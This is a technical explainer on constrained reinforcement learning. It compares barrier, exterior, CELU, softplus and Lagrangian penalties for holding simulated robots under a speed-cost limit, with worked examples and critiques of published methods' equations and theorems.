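# Barrier penalties and exploration bonuses near constraint limits in reinforcement learning

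## What a constrained learner is asked to do

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a neural network, learns by trial and error to collect reward. At each time step, the agent observes the current state and picks an action. Its surroundings then move to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The agent's policy gives the probability of picking each action in each state. A policy's return is the average total reward it collects over an episode, which is one run from start to finish. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest return.

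Constrained reinforcement learning gives the learner a cost as well as a reward, and sets a limit on the cost. If the designer instead subtracted points from the reward for bad behaviour, they would have to guess how many to subtract. Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017), in *Constrained Policy Optimization*, argue that it is often more convenient to specify a reward and a constraint separately. Their example is an industrial robot arm learning to assemble a new product without damaging itself or the plant, or harming people working nearby.

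### A robot with a speed limit

A common test problem rewards a simulated robot for running but assigns a cost when it runs too fast. It belongs to Safety-Gymnasium, a suite of tasks that Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Safety-Gymnasium*. According to the suite's documentation page, *Safe Velocity*, the cost is 1 for each step over the speed threshold and 0 for every other step. The threshold is half the top speed that the same robot reached after a million steps of training without any constraint, which is about 3.21 for the two-legged HalfCheetah and about 0.74 for the one-legged Hopper.

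Ji and colleagues allow a cost of 25 per episode. On HalfCheetah, their unconstrained baseline incurred 36.77 times that limit, or about 919 speeding steps per episode. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026) keeps both the binary cost and the limit of 25, and *CRAX* (2026), a newer benchmark, keeps the binary cost but lets the user adjust the limit.

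Anyone comparing two papers needs to check their limits first, because problems with nearly the same name can be quite different. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the same robots but sets each limit at half the cost of an unconstrained agent, which gives 250 for Hopper and 450 for HalfCheetah. Its episodes last at most 1,000 steps, so HalfCheetah may speed for 45% of a full episode, while the usual limit allows 2.5%.

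A problem of this kind is called a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next under each action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, and one or more cost functions, each with its own limit. A policy π has return R(π) and expected cost per episode C(π), and the cost limit is d. A policy is feasible if C(π) ≤ d, and the task is to find the feasible policy with the highest R(π).

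Slack is the distance to the limit, s = d − C(π). It is positive while the policy meets the constraint and negative once the policy violates it. A policy that averages 20 speeding steps under a limit of 25 has a slack of 5. Many papers use the opposite sign and call the quantity the constraint value, g = C(π) − d.

The theory usually discounts rewards and costs, multiplying those that arrive t steps into the episode by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1, commonly 0.99. Benchmark scores are undiscounted totals. The pseudocode of Yang and colleagues averages discounted costs with γ = 0.99, but a cost of at most 1 per step then adds up to at most 100, so a limit of 250 could never be reached. Their trained Hopper finished with an average cost of 239.5, just under the limit, so the experiments presumably used undiscounted totals. Anyone who reimplements such a method has to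 use the same convention for the cost and the limit.

### What the limit does and does not forbid

The limit applies to the average cost over episodes. A policy that never speeds in nine episodes and speeds for 250 steps in the tenth has an average cost of 25 and is feasible. *IPO* (Liu, Ding and Liu, 2019) distinguishes such cumulative constraints from instantaneous ones, which every action must satisfy, such as a bound on how far a robot arm may twist. A CMDP with an average limit does not enforce instantaneous constraints, even if training goes well.

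The learner cannot observe the current policy's true average cost, so it estimates it by running the policy for a batch of episodes and taking the mean. Yang and colleagues collect 10,000 steps per update, which is about ten full-length episodes. Every statement about slack during training relies on an estimate like this.

A constrained learner may have to meet the limit throughout training or only with its final policy. Training produces a long sequence of policies, and the final one may be feasible even if hundreds of earlier ones were not. In an experiment by Achiam and colleagues, a simulated four-legged robot trained with a Lagrangian method stayed roughly within its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its constraint cost spiked. Such methods usually settle on a feasible policy, but they don't guarantee that the earlier ones are feasible. Violations during training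 harm no one in a simulator, but they matter on a physical robot because they really happen.

A table of final scores therefore describes only the finished policy, and it may contradict the paper's summary of the results. Ji and colleagues write that all the constrained algorithms kept their average cost within the limit on the speed tasks, but their table shows one of them, a trust-region method with a Lagrange multiplier, at 2.38 times the limit on the Humanoid robot.

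### How the policy improves

Most methods in this field train a policy with policy gradients. The learner runs the current policy, works out which actions did better than usual, and adjusts the network's parameters to make those actions more probable. It repeats this many times, with fresh data each time.

The advantage of an action in a given state is the expected future reward after taking that action, minus the expected future reward from following the policy in that state. The cost advantage is the same difference for future cost. For the running robot, a hard push of the leg just below the speed threshold may have both a positive reward advantage and a positive cost advantage, and a constrained method has to resolve this conflict.

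The data become a poor guide once the policy differs a lot from the one that collected them. A trust region limits how far one update may move the policy. This change is usually measured by the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO) maximises the expected advantage subject to an average KL divergence of at most δ, and Yang and colleagues set δ to 0.01.

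Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) gets a similar effect with less computation by clipping. Let r be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be the action's advantage. PPO maximises the average of min(r·A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A), where clip limits r to the interval from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a good action adds nothing more to the objective once the new policy makes it more than 1.2 times as probable as before, and a bad action adds nothing more once its probability falls below 0.8 times the old value. Clipping removes the incentive to move the policy further, but it doesn't strictly prevent larger changes.

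### Estimating the cost of a policy that has not run yet

A constrained learner needs one more thing: the cost of the *new* policy, before running it. The standard estimate, which Achiam and colleagues introduced for this purpose, uses only data from the old one:

estimated cost of new policy = cost of old policy + (expected cost advantage) / (1 − γ)

The expectation is taken over the states that the old policy visited and the actions that the new policy would take there. An exact formula exists, but it requires the states that the new policy will visit, which are not yet available. Replacing them with the old states gives a surrogate. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes such surrogates as first-order approximations, meaning that their value and gradient are correct at the old policy. They become less accurate as the new policy moves away from the old one, so *First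 Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (2020) treats the cost surrogate as good only while the two policies are close in KL divergence. The trust region therefore helps keep both the cost and reward estimates accurate.

Dividing by (1 − γ) turns a per-step average into a discounted total. With γ = 0.99, this multiplies the average by 100. Suppose the old policy has a discounted cost of 20, the limit is 25, and the new policy's actions have an expected cost advantage of 0.03. The estimate is then 20 + 3 = 23, which leaves a slack of 2. At an advantage of 0.05, the slack would be zero. An error of 0.01 in the expected advantage changes the estimate by 1.

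Achiam and colleagues also prove that if an update satisfies the surrogate constraint and stays inside the trust region, the true cost exceeds the limit by at most √(2δ)·γ·e/(1 − γ)², where e is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy has in any state. At δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is about 1,400·e. If the cost per step is 0 or 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound adds no information once e passes roughly 0.07. In their experiments, the method held the cost close to the limit, and almost exactly on it in the simplest tasks, so the bound is a good reason to take small steps but a poor estimate of the actual overshoot.

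### A price on cost

With estimates of return and cost in hand, the learner still has to trade one against the other. The classical device is the Lagrange multiplier λ, a price in return put on one unit of cost. Instead of maximising return under a limit, the learner maximises

R(π) − λ·(C(π) − d)

with λ at zero or above and no separate constraint. At the right price, which the literature writes as λ*, the best policy under the limit is also a best policy for this priced objective. If λ is too low, speeding pays and the robot speeds. If it is too high, the robot gives up return that the limit would have allowed.

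Guessing a penalty weight and leaving it fixed works badly. Achiam and colleagues tested fixed weights on a four-legged robot that earns reward for running in a wide circle but must stay inside a narrower safe region. With a weight of 1, the robot pursued reward and violated the constraint heavily. When the weight was 5, it minimised violations but never learned to earn any reward.

A made-up numerical example shows the sensitivity and will also serve to compare penalties. Suppose a policy is summarized by its average cost c, the limit on c is 25, and the best return available at cost c is 10√c. The first few speeding steps add the most return, and later ones add less and less.

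| Average cost c | Return 10√c | Slack | Return gained per extra unit of cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 40 | 9 | 1.25 |
| 25 | 50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 36 | 60 | −11 | 0.83 |

The best allowed return is 50, at c = 25. The last column gives the slope of the return curve, 5/√c. At the limit the slope is 1, so allowing one more unit of cost would raise the return by about one unit. This slope at the limit is λ*, so here λ* = 1. A learner given a fixed penalty of λ per unit of cost would choose the c at which the slope equals λ, which is c = 25/λ². If λ is 0.9, the cost is about 30.9, well over the limit. If λ is 1.1, the cost is about 20.7 and the return is 45.5 instead of 50. An error of 10% in λ therefore changes the cost by roughly a fifth. λ* also depends on the units of reward. If the designer multiplies all rewards by ten, λ* becomes 10 and the best policy stays the same.

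Real tasks may not have such a tidy curve. On HalfCheetah with a cost limit of 25, the eight constrained algorithms in Ji and colleagues' table achieve 0.25 to 0.48 times the unconstrained baseline's return. Their costs range from zero to just over the limit, and higher costs do not go with higher returns. Comparing different algorithms does not measure λ* cleanly, but the pattern suggests that the last few permitted speeding steps add very little return on this task, and hence that λ* is small.

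In practice nobody knows λ* beforehand, so the learner has to estimate λ as it trains. A Lagrangian method sets λ from past violations, raising it after batches whose cost exceeded the limit and lowering it after batches that stayed below. λ therefore depends partly on how earlier policies behaved. A barrier method uses the current slack instead. Its penalty already acts while the policy is feasible and grows steeper as the slack shrinks, and the slope at the current slack, usually called an implicit multiplier, serves as λ. Liu and colleagues use this correspondence to bound how much return their barrier method gives up.

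### Two methods called PCPO

Yang and colleagues' Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization (PCPO) combines a barrier penalty with an added reward for exploring near the limit. An older method, Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization, has the same abbreviation and a first author also named Yang, but it uses no barrier. Each of its updates first takes a trust-region step for reward alone, then projects the result back to the nearest policy that satisfies the cost constraint, according to the OmniSafe software library's documentation page on the method.

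The PCPO column in Ji and colleagues' results is for the projection method, and OmniSafe also runs the projection method when a user asks for "PCPO". Neither is evidence about the newer method, which is more safely shortened to Proactive CPO.

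## Choosing a penalty that acts before the limit

A penalty method replaces the separate constraint with a penalty φ and maximises R(π) − φ(g), where g = −s is the constraint value. Adding a constant to φ leaves the best policy unchanged, so training depends on the slope of φ and not on its height. The slope is the implicit multiplier, which is the extra return needed to justify one more unit of cost.

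This makes it fairly easy to predict where training should end. The learner lets cost rise as long as another unit brings in more return than the penalty takes away, and it stops where the two are equal. In the earlier example, with a return of 10√c, another unit of cost brings in 5/√c, so λ* is 1 at the limit of 25. If a smooth penalty has a slope of exactly 1 at the limit, the learner stops there. A larger slope makes it stop below the limit, and a smaller one makes it go over. This assumes that return grows more and more slowly with cost, as it does here, and that the penalty never gets less steep as cost rises. Since nobody knows λ* beforehand, a learner with a smooth penalty will nearly always stop slightly above or below the limit, and the designer has to make sure it stops below.

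### The logarithmic barrier

Interior-point Policy Optimization (IPO), the method of Liu and colleagues, subtracts

φ = −(1/τ)·log(s)

from PPO's clipped objective, with one such term for each constraint. The barrier parameter τ is a positive constant, which Liu and colleagues write as t. As the slack shrinks, −log(s) rises, slowly at first and then without bound. The slope with respect to cost is 1/(τs), so halving the slack doubles the push away from the limit.

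The table gives this slope for τ = 20, one of the two values that Liu and colleagues plot. The last column is for an extended version of the barrier, which the next subsection explains.

| Slack s | Slope of the log barrier | Slope of the extended barrier |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0025 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.001 | 1,000/20 = 50 | 20 |
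| 0 | unbounded | 20 |
| below 0 | undefined | 20 |

The learner settles at a slack s of about 1/(τλ*), where 1/(τs) equals λ*. In the example, the slack is 0.05, which puts the cost at 24.95. The learner gives up a little return for this slack, and τ controls how much.

A log barrier doesn't require knowing λ* in advance, because its slope exceeds the return from an extra unit of cost somewhere before the limit, however large that return is. But the logarithm is undefined when the slack is zero or negative, so the starting policy has to be strictly inside the limit, and every later cost estimate has to stay inside too.

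A logarithmic barrier steepens gradually as the slack shrinks, although people often describe barriers as if they switched on near the limit. Yang and colleagues write that their preemptive penalty "automatically activates" as the policy nears the boundary, and they illustrate it with a curve that is above zero only for slacks between 0 and 1. The curve crosses zero at a slack of 1 because log(1) = 0, but its slope doesn't jump there. With τ = 20, the slope is 0.025 at a slack of 2, 0.05 at a slack of 1 and 0.1 at a slack of 0.5. The crossing point also depends on the units of cost. If the designer counted speeding steps in hundreds, the curve would cross zero at a slack of 100 steps. Under a limit of 25 the slack can never exceed 25, so the slope is at least 0.002 for every feasible policy, although a slope of 0.002 is too weak to matter much.

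### Extending the barrier past the limit

The extended log barrier comes from image segmentation, where a neural network labels the pixels of a picture. Kervadec, Dolz and colleagues (2019), in *Constrained Deep Networks*, wanted to impose constraints on the network's output, such as a maximum size for the region that it marks as an organ. An ordinary log barrier would have required initial network parameters that already satisfied all the constraints, and finding those is a hard constrained problem in its own right. They therefore kept the logarithm down to a slack of 1/τ² and continued it as a straight line:

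φ = −(1/τ)·log(s) if s ≥ 1/τ²

φ = −τs + (2/τ)·log(τ) + 1/τ if s < 1/τ²

The two pieces join smoothly at s = 1/τ². The logarithmic piece equals (2/τ)·log(τ) there, and so does the linear piece, because its −τs term equals −1/τ and cancels the final 1/τ. The slope of the logarithmic piece at that point has magnitude 1/(τ·1/τ²) = τ, which matches the line. The penalty is therefore defined for every policy, feasible or not, and its slope never exceeds τ in magnitude.

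Yang and colleagues use this barrier in Proactive CPO, with a default of τ = 20. They also justify the straight line by noting that the plain barrier's gradient is unbounded near the limit. They keep τ constant, whereas *Bounding boxes for weakly supervised segmentation* (2020) gives the same formula with a parameter that grows during training. *Beyond pixel-wise supervision for segmentation* (2021) explains that this growth gradually tightens the constraints until the barrier closes.

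At τ = 20, the pieces join at a slack of 0.0025, or one speeding step in 400 episodes. Proactive CPO uses only about ten episodes per update, so its measured average cost on a speed task changes in steps of about 0.1. The slope is 0.5 at a measured slack of 0.1 and 20 at zero. Although the formula is smooth, estimating the cost from so few episodes may therefore make the penalty's slope forty times steeper from one batch to the next.

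#### Why τ must be at least λ*

The drawback of capping the slope is that, beyond the limit, the extended barrier becomes a fixed penalty of τ per unit of cost. This penalty keeps the optimum within the limit only if τ ≥ λ*. In the running example, a few values of τ give the following results.

| τ | Slack at which the pieces join | Cost at which the learner settles (limit 25) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 2,500 |
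| 0.5 | 4 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 25 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 24.5 |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 24.95 |

With τ = 0.1 the join is at a slack of 100, which no policy can have under a limit of 25, so the penalty is a straight line of slope 0.1 for every policy. The learner keeps adding cost until 5/√c falls to 0.1, at c = 2,500. A plain log barrier with the same τ would stop the learner at a cost of 16.8, far inside the limit, because its slope still becomes infinite at the limit. A small τ therefore makes IPO too cautious but can make a method with the extended barrier ignore the limit.

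Even τ = 20 may not be enough because λ* grows with the scale of the reward. With rewards 100 times larger, the learner in the example would settle at a cost of 625.

This failure is less likely in practice because some methods measure reward per step but cost over a whole trajectory. Yang and colleagues maximise the average reward advantage per step, but their constraint value is a discounted total, with the cost advantage divided by 1 − γ. Liu and colleagues also combine a per-step reward term with the cost of a whole trajectory. With γ = 0.99, the reward term is a hundred times smaller than it would be as a discounted total, and so is the λ* that τ must exceed. The smaller reward term also makes the learner leave more slack. If the costs in the running example are discounted totals, the slack at τ = 20 grows from 0.05 to about 4.5. Anyone copying τ from one implementation to another should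 check whether both divide by 1 − γ in the same places. From here on, λ* is in the units of whichever objective the method maximises.

#### The correct gradient

To implement the extended barrier, one needs its gradient with respect to the policy's parameters. By the chain rule this is

∇φ = slope × 1/(1 − γ) × E[(cost advantage)·∇log π]

where the slope is 1/(τs) on the logarithmic piece and τ on the line, and ∇log π is the direction in which the parameters must move to make the sampled action more probable. The learner subtracts this gradient, so it makes actions with a positive cost advantage less probable.

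Equation 6 in Yang and colleagues' paper gives the wrong gradient for the barrier they define. It has the right factor, 1/(τs(1 − γ)), but also divides by (γ − 1)·φ. Since φ is zero at a slack of 1, the expression diverges there. It also has the wrong sign at every slack between 1/τ² and 1, where φ is positive and γ − 1 is negative. At τ = 20, γ = 0.99 and a slack of 0.1, the extra division multiplies the correct gradient by about −870, so the learner would move quickly towards higher cost. The equation also has no separate case for the straight line. The conference version repeats the error. The mistake is probably only in the write-up, since a learner that followed the equation could hardly have finished as near the limit as the reported ones did. Using automatic differentiation to compute the barrier's gradient avoids the problem.

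### Penalties that wait for a breach

An exterior penalty is zero while the policy meets the constraint. The simplest is the one in Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (P3O), which *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) introduced:

φ = κ·max(0, g)

The function max(0, g) is known as a ReLU in machine learning. The penalty's slope is 0 inside the limit and κ outside, and this corner lets it put the optimum exactly at the limit, which a smooth penalty cannot do. With κ = 2 in the running example, the learner gains from extra cost at every point below 25 because the penalty is zero there. Above 25 it loses, since each extra unit of cost adds less than 1 to the reward and 2 to the penalty. The optimum is therefore at 25, as it is for any κ of at least 1. *CSPO* (2026) restates the general condition that κ must be at least the largest of the optimal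 multipliers. A penalty that meets this condition is called exact in optimisation theory. If κ is too small, the penalty fails just as the straight line of the extended barrier does, and κ = 0.5 gives a cost of 100.

Training may not approach the optimum smoothly, even when the optimum is exact. The penalty has no effect while any slack remains, and κ applies in full as soon as the policy crosses the limit. If each update changes the cost by a few units, the policy can go back and forth across the limit without settling.

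Kervadec and colleagues describe a related problem with several constraints. If a policy satisfies constraint A but violates constraint B, an exterior penalty for A contributes no gradient. The next update then depends only on B and the original objective, and may well violate A. The following update repairs A, perhaps by violating B again. A barrier avoids this because it still pushes the policy away from A's limit while A is satisfied. Kervadec and colleagues were discussing the quadratic penalty common in segmentation, max(0, g)², which is also zero inside the limit. Its slope is still zero at the limit, so the learner always ends up slightly over whenever crossing the limit would increase return.

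Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization (EPO) keeps the penalty at zero inside the limit. *Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization with Penalty Metric Network under Constraints* (2024) argues that this leaves the agent free to explore feasible policies. The method learns two estimates of future cost, one growing linearly with the violation and one quadratically, and mixes them with an adjustable weight. A filter removes any penalty on a feasible policy. The linear part handles small violations and the quadratic part handles severe ones, for which the paper considers P3O's constant slope too weak. The paper also objects that IPO's penalty becomes excessive near the limit and that IPO can't start from a policy that violates the constraint. The extended barrier partly answers both objections, but the learner still gives up some slack.

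IPO starts to penalise before a breach, because its penalty's slope is positive at every positive slack. Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025), in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, say that IPO and P3O both start to penalise only after a breach, which is true only of P3O. The confusion may come from Liu and colleagues, who describe an ideal penalty that is zero for a feasible policy and infinite for an infeasible one, and write that the log barrier meets these requirements. The log barrier only approximates this ideal, and it acts before the limit because the approximation is imperfect.

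### An exponential approach to the limit

Hazra and colleagues propose their own penalty in Incrementally Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization (IP3O). They illustrate the problem with a robot that must reach a rock on the far side of a pond. The shortest path runs along the water's edge, where a small error would put the robot in the water. Some incentive to keep away from the edge is useful, but if it keeps growing with distance, the robot takes a very long detour or never arrives.

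This rules out a leaky ReLU, which has a constant, smaller slope inside the limit and so rewards extra caution equally at any distance. They choose the continuously differentiable exponential linear unit (CELU) instead:

φ = η·g if g ≥ 0

φ = η·α·(exp(g/α) − 1) if g < 0

The penalty's slope at slack s is η·exp(−s/α) inside the limit and η at the limit and beyond. The constant α sets how quickly the slope fades inside the limit. ELU, an older function, has nearly the same formula, but CELU is preferred because ELU has a corner at the limit unless α = 1.

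Hazra and colleagues call the part inside the limit an incentive because φ is negative there, but it works the same way as a preemptive penalty. Adding ηα to φ everywhere turns the incentive into a positive penalty that fades to zero deep inside the limit, without changing the best policy.

The learner settles where η·exp(−s/α) = λ*, which gives

s = α·ln(η/λ*)

provided that η is at least λ*. Hazra and colleagues use α = 0.5 on the speed tasks. With an illustrative η of 2 and λ* = 1, the formula gives a slack of 0.35, and in the running example the exact figure is 0.34, because the return curve is slightly steeper just below the limit. A smaller η than λ* would again let the cost run over.

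This shape differs from the log barrier mostly in how quickly its slope shrinks away from the limit. With η = 2 and α = 0.5, the slope is 0.27 at a slack of 1, compared with 0.05 for the log barrier at τ = 20. At a slack of 10, the slopes are about 4 × 10⁻⁹ and 0.005, respectively. The final slack is also less sensitive to λ*. If λ* falls from 1 to 0.01, the final slack rises from 0.35 to 2.6 with CELU and from 0.05 to 5 with the log barrier.

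Hazra and colleagues varied α on the HalfCheetah and Humanoid robots with a cost limit of 25. At α = 0.1 the return was higher, but the policy often violated the constraint. At 0.5 the policy satisfied the constraint best and still earned a reasonable return, and higher values brought no significant improvement. The formula suggests why violations were frequent at α = 0.1. With the same illustrative η, the slack is only about 0.07, which ordinary variation between batches would easily exceed.

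#### A theorem that claims too much

The first theorem in the IP3O paper states that training leads to a solution of the original constrained problem for any η ≥ λ*. This cannot be right for η above λ*. In the example with η = 2, the learner stops at a cost of 24.66 and a return of 49.66, although a return of 50 is possible at a cost of 25.

The fault is in the proof in Hazra and colleagues' supplement, which requires the penalty φ to be at least λ*·g for every policy. This holds over the limit, because there φ = η·g and η ≥ λ*. For policies under the limit, the proof's only justification is that CELU never falls below −α, which is true but not sufficient. At a slack of 0.1, with the numbers above, φ is 2·0.5·(exp(−0.2) − 1) = −0.18, while λ*·g is −0.1, so the inequality fails. With these settings it fails at every slack between 0 and about 0.8. It holds at all slacks only when η equals λ*,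 and a designer could choose that value only by luck.

P3O is exact when η ≥ λ* because its penalty has a corner at the limit. IP3O smooths out that corner so that the penalty acts before the limit, but it loses this exactness as a result. Hazra and colleagues partly acknowledge this, noting that the cost term may reduce the optimal return, and a second theorem allows for an error that depends on α. The remaining slack is small and may well be worth having, but it makes IP3O an approximate method, like IPO.

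### A penalty that leaks through the limit

Permeable Penalty Barrier-based Policy Optimization (P2BPO; Dey, Dasgupta and Dey, 2024) smooths the corner of P3O's ReLU penalty. The paper illustrates this with a small grid in which an agent may step on at most two hazardous squares on its way to a diamond. An exterior penalty is zero whether the path has two hazards or none. P2BPO applies a fraction of the penalty on the feasible side of the limit, so a path with two hazards incurs some penalty and paths with fewer incur much less.

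The function is known as softplus:

φ(x) = (1/β)·ln(1 + exp(βx))

where x is the constraint value in the units of the objective. Its slope at a slack of s in those units is 1/(1 + exp(βs)), which is one half at the limit and approaches 1 far beyond it. The constant β controls the permeability, and a large β brings back the sharp corner of the ReLU.

A slope that can never exceed 1 is a serious restriction because λ* can take any value. The learner settles within the limit only if λ* is at most one half. In the running example, λ* is 1, and with β = 1 the learner exceeds the limit and settles at a cost of about 27.9. Dey and colleagues also multiply the constraint value by 1 − γ before applying softplus. At γ = 0.99, this makes the curve 100 times wider in units of cost, and the same learner would settle at about 68. λ* does not shrink because the reward and cost terms have the same scale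 here.

They state that the optimal value of the penalised objective differs from the optimal constrained return by at most m·ln(2)/β, where m is the number of constraints, but their proof shows only that it can't be lower by more than this. It can be much higher if the policy violates the constraint. If the rewards in the example were ten times larger, the learner would reach a cost of about 2,500 however large β was.

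The full method is probably safer than this, because Dey and colleagues describe an adaptive factor χ that starts low and follows the update rule of a Lagrange multiplier. They introduce χ as a multiplier on the exterior penalty that softplus replaces, and their pseudocode updates it throughout training, but χ is missing from the final objective and the proof. If the program multiplies softplus by χ, as it presumably does, the slope at the limit is χ/2. χ then stops changing only when the average cost is at the limit, which requires χ = 2λ*. This would make P2BPO with an adaptive χ a cross between a barrier and a Lagrangian method, and its permeability would affect how the learner approaches the limit more than the average cost it ends at.

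### What the shapes have in common

The table lists the slopes and settling points, with λ* in the units of each method's own objective. In the P2BPO row, χ is treated as fixed and slack is measured after multiplying by 1 − γ.

| Penalty | Slope at slack s | Slope past the limit | Slack at which the learner settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log barrier (IPO) | 1/(τs) | undefined | about 1/(τλ*) |
| Extended log barrier (Proactive CPO) | 1/(τs), at most τ | τ | about 1/(τλ*), if τ > λ* |
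| CELU (IP3O) | η·exp(−s/α) | η | about α·ln(η/λ*), if η ≥ λ* |
| Softplus (P2BPO) | χ/(1 + exp(βs)) | from χ/2 up to χ | about (1/β)·ln(χ/λ* − 1), if χ ≥ 2λ* |
| ReLU (P3O) | 0 | κ | 0, if κ ≥ λ* |

Every penalty that is defined past the limit has a constant that must be large enough compared with λ*. Only the plain log barrier has no such constant, because it is undefined there. It may therefore appeal in theory to a designer who has a safe starting policy and little idea of λ*, but a single bad cost estimate is enough to break it. For most neural networks trained from scratch, one of the extended or bounded shapes is more practical. The first thing to check is whether τ, η or χ is comfortably above any plausible λ*, and the second is the setting that controls the slack. In the extended log barrier that setting is also τ, but CELU and softplus have a separate constant for it, which makes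 them a little easier to adjust.

### Does the shape matter in practice?

Yang and colleagues tried to answer this for Proactive CPO. On their four speed-limited robots, they replaced the extended log barrier with a quadratic function, τg² with τ = 1, and with an exponential function, exp(τg) with τ = 0.01, and left the rest of the algorithm unchanged. They chose values of τ that they had found to work well. They also tried an inverse barrier but left out its results because it performed poorly. They report that the log barrier gave the most stable training and near-optimal returns on all four robots, but they show only training curves, without a table of final returns and costs, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

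The comparison is also less informative about shape than it seems. As written, the quadratic function penalizes distance from the limit on either side, so it isn't a barrier. Its slope is 2τg, which is negative whenever the policy is under the limit. At a slack of 10 and τ = 1, the slope is −20, so the penalty strongly pushes the learner to use up its remaining slack. In the running example, the learner would settle at a cost of about 25.5, slightly over the limit.

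The exponential function does act before the limit, but it is much weaker than the extended log barrier. With τ = 0.01, its slope at the limit is 0.01, compared with 20 for the barrier. It can hold the learner within the limit only if λ* is at most 0.01 in the units of the objective. That may be enough on some tasks, given the small scale of the reward term, but any difference in the curves could come from the penalty's strength as easily as from its shape. The slope also changes very little with slack. A hundred units inside the limit, it is still 0.0037, more than a third of its value at the limit, so this version behaves almost like a constant penalty per unit of cost.

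A fairer test would give each function the same slope at a chosen slack and the same slope beyond the limit, then compare the final costs and returns. CELU would be a natural competitor, since it has the same straight line outside the limit and differs only in how its slope decreases inside. The published ablation is some evidence that the extended log barrier works better than the two alternatives Yang and colleagues tried, but it doesn't establish that the logarithm is the best shape for a preemptive penalty.

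## Choosing between a barrier and a Lagrangian penalty

Every penalty compared so far keeps its shape throughout training. A Lagrangian method instead subtracts λ·g, a straight line, and changes the slope λ after each batch of episodes:

λ ← max(0, λ + K·g)

Here g is the measured constraint value and K is a small step size. With K = 0.01 and a limit of 25, a batch that averages 30 speeding steps raises λ by 0.05, and a batch that averages 20 lowers it by the same amount. As long as λ stays above zero, it equals its starting value plus K times the sum of all past values of g.

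A barrier's implicit multiplier is determined by the slack alone, whereas a Lagrangian method's λ depends on how the learner reached that slack and can take almost any value there.

### What the Lagrangian penalty does inside the limit

Yang and colleagues motivate Proactive CPO by describing the Lagrangian penalty as zero for every policy that meets the constraint and positive only after a violation. They write that near the boundary "there is no penalty or change in gradient."

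This is accurate for the learner's first approach to the limit. λ usually starts at or near zero (*CSPO* starts it at 0.001 in its experiments), and while the slack is positive, the update can only lower it. The penalty therefore does little or nothing to restrain the policy until it first exceeds the limit.

Once λ is positive, the picture is wrong, because the penalty λ·g has the same slope on both sides of the limit. With λ = 1, another unit of cost has to bring in one unit of return to be worthwhile, whether the slack is 10 or −10. A Lagrangian method couldn't hold the cost at the limit otherwise. In the running example, with a return of 10√c and a limit of 25, staying at 25 requires a slope of exactly 1. Yang and colleagues write the Lagrangian term as λ·g in their appendix, which contradicts their picture. They are right that the slope doesn't grow as the slack shrinks, since λ stays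 constant within an update.

The picture does fit a multiplier that reacts instantly. In the theory, λ is the value that minimises R(π) − λ·g for the current policy. Because this expression is linear in λ, if λ is limited to between 0 and some maximum, the minimum is at 0 for every policy under the limit and at the maximum for every policy over it. *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2026) calls this response "bang-bang" and proposes a smoother one, which a short numerical search finds after each batch. A bang-bang multiplier would turn the Lagrangian method into P3O's ReLU penalty, with κ equal to the maximum. Updating λ in small steps allows it to settle at λ* instead, but also causes delay, the method's main fault.

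### What the delay costs

Suppose that the policy step size in the running example is 1, so each update changes the average cost c by 5/√c − λ, the return from another unit of cost minus the penalty on it. Suppose also that the step size for λ is 0.01 and that the learner starts under the limit with λ = 0. Cost then rises by a little over 1 per update and is still rising by 1 when it reaches the limit of 25. Holding it there requires λ = 1, but λ is still 0. Each update raises λ by 0.01 for each unit of cost over the limit, so λ reaches 1 only after the violations add up to 100.

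Near the limit, the excess cost x = c − 25 approximately obeys

x″ + 0.02·x′ + 0.01·x = 0

where each prime is a rate of change per update. The same equation describes a weight on a spring with a little friction. The spring comes from λ, and the friction comes from the return curve, whose slope falls by 0.02 for each extra unit of cost. The solution gives these values:

| Updates since cost first reached 25 | Average cost | λ |
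|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 0 |
| 15 | 33.6 | 0.83 |
| 32 | 25.0 | 1.73 |
| 46 | 18.7 | 1.13 |
| 63 | 25.0 | 0.47 |
| 78 | 29.6 | 0.91 |

The cost peaks about 8.6 units over the limit, some 15 updates after crossing it. (Iterating the updates with the exact return curve gives 8.9.) By the time the cost is back at the limit of 25, λ has risen to 1.73, so the learner keeps cutting cost and gives up return unnecessarily. The cycle lasts about 63 updates, and each swing is a little over half the size of the one a cycle earlier. Between updates 32 and 63, the policy is under the limit but λ never falls below 0.47, whereas under Yang and colleagues' description the penalty would be zero throughout.

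*Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) reports this pattern in real training runs. On a task with a simulated four-legged robot and a cost limit of 200, cost and λ both oscillated throughout training, with λ a quarter of a cycle behind. The usual update for λ is an integral controller, which acts on the accumulated sum of past errors, and control engineers see the same lag in integral controllers that are badly tuned.

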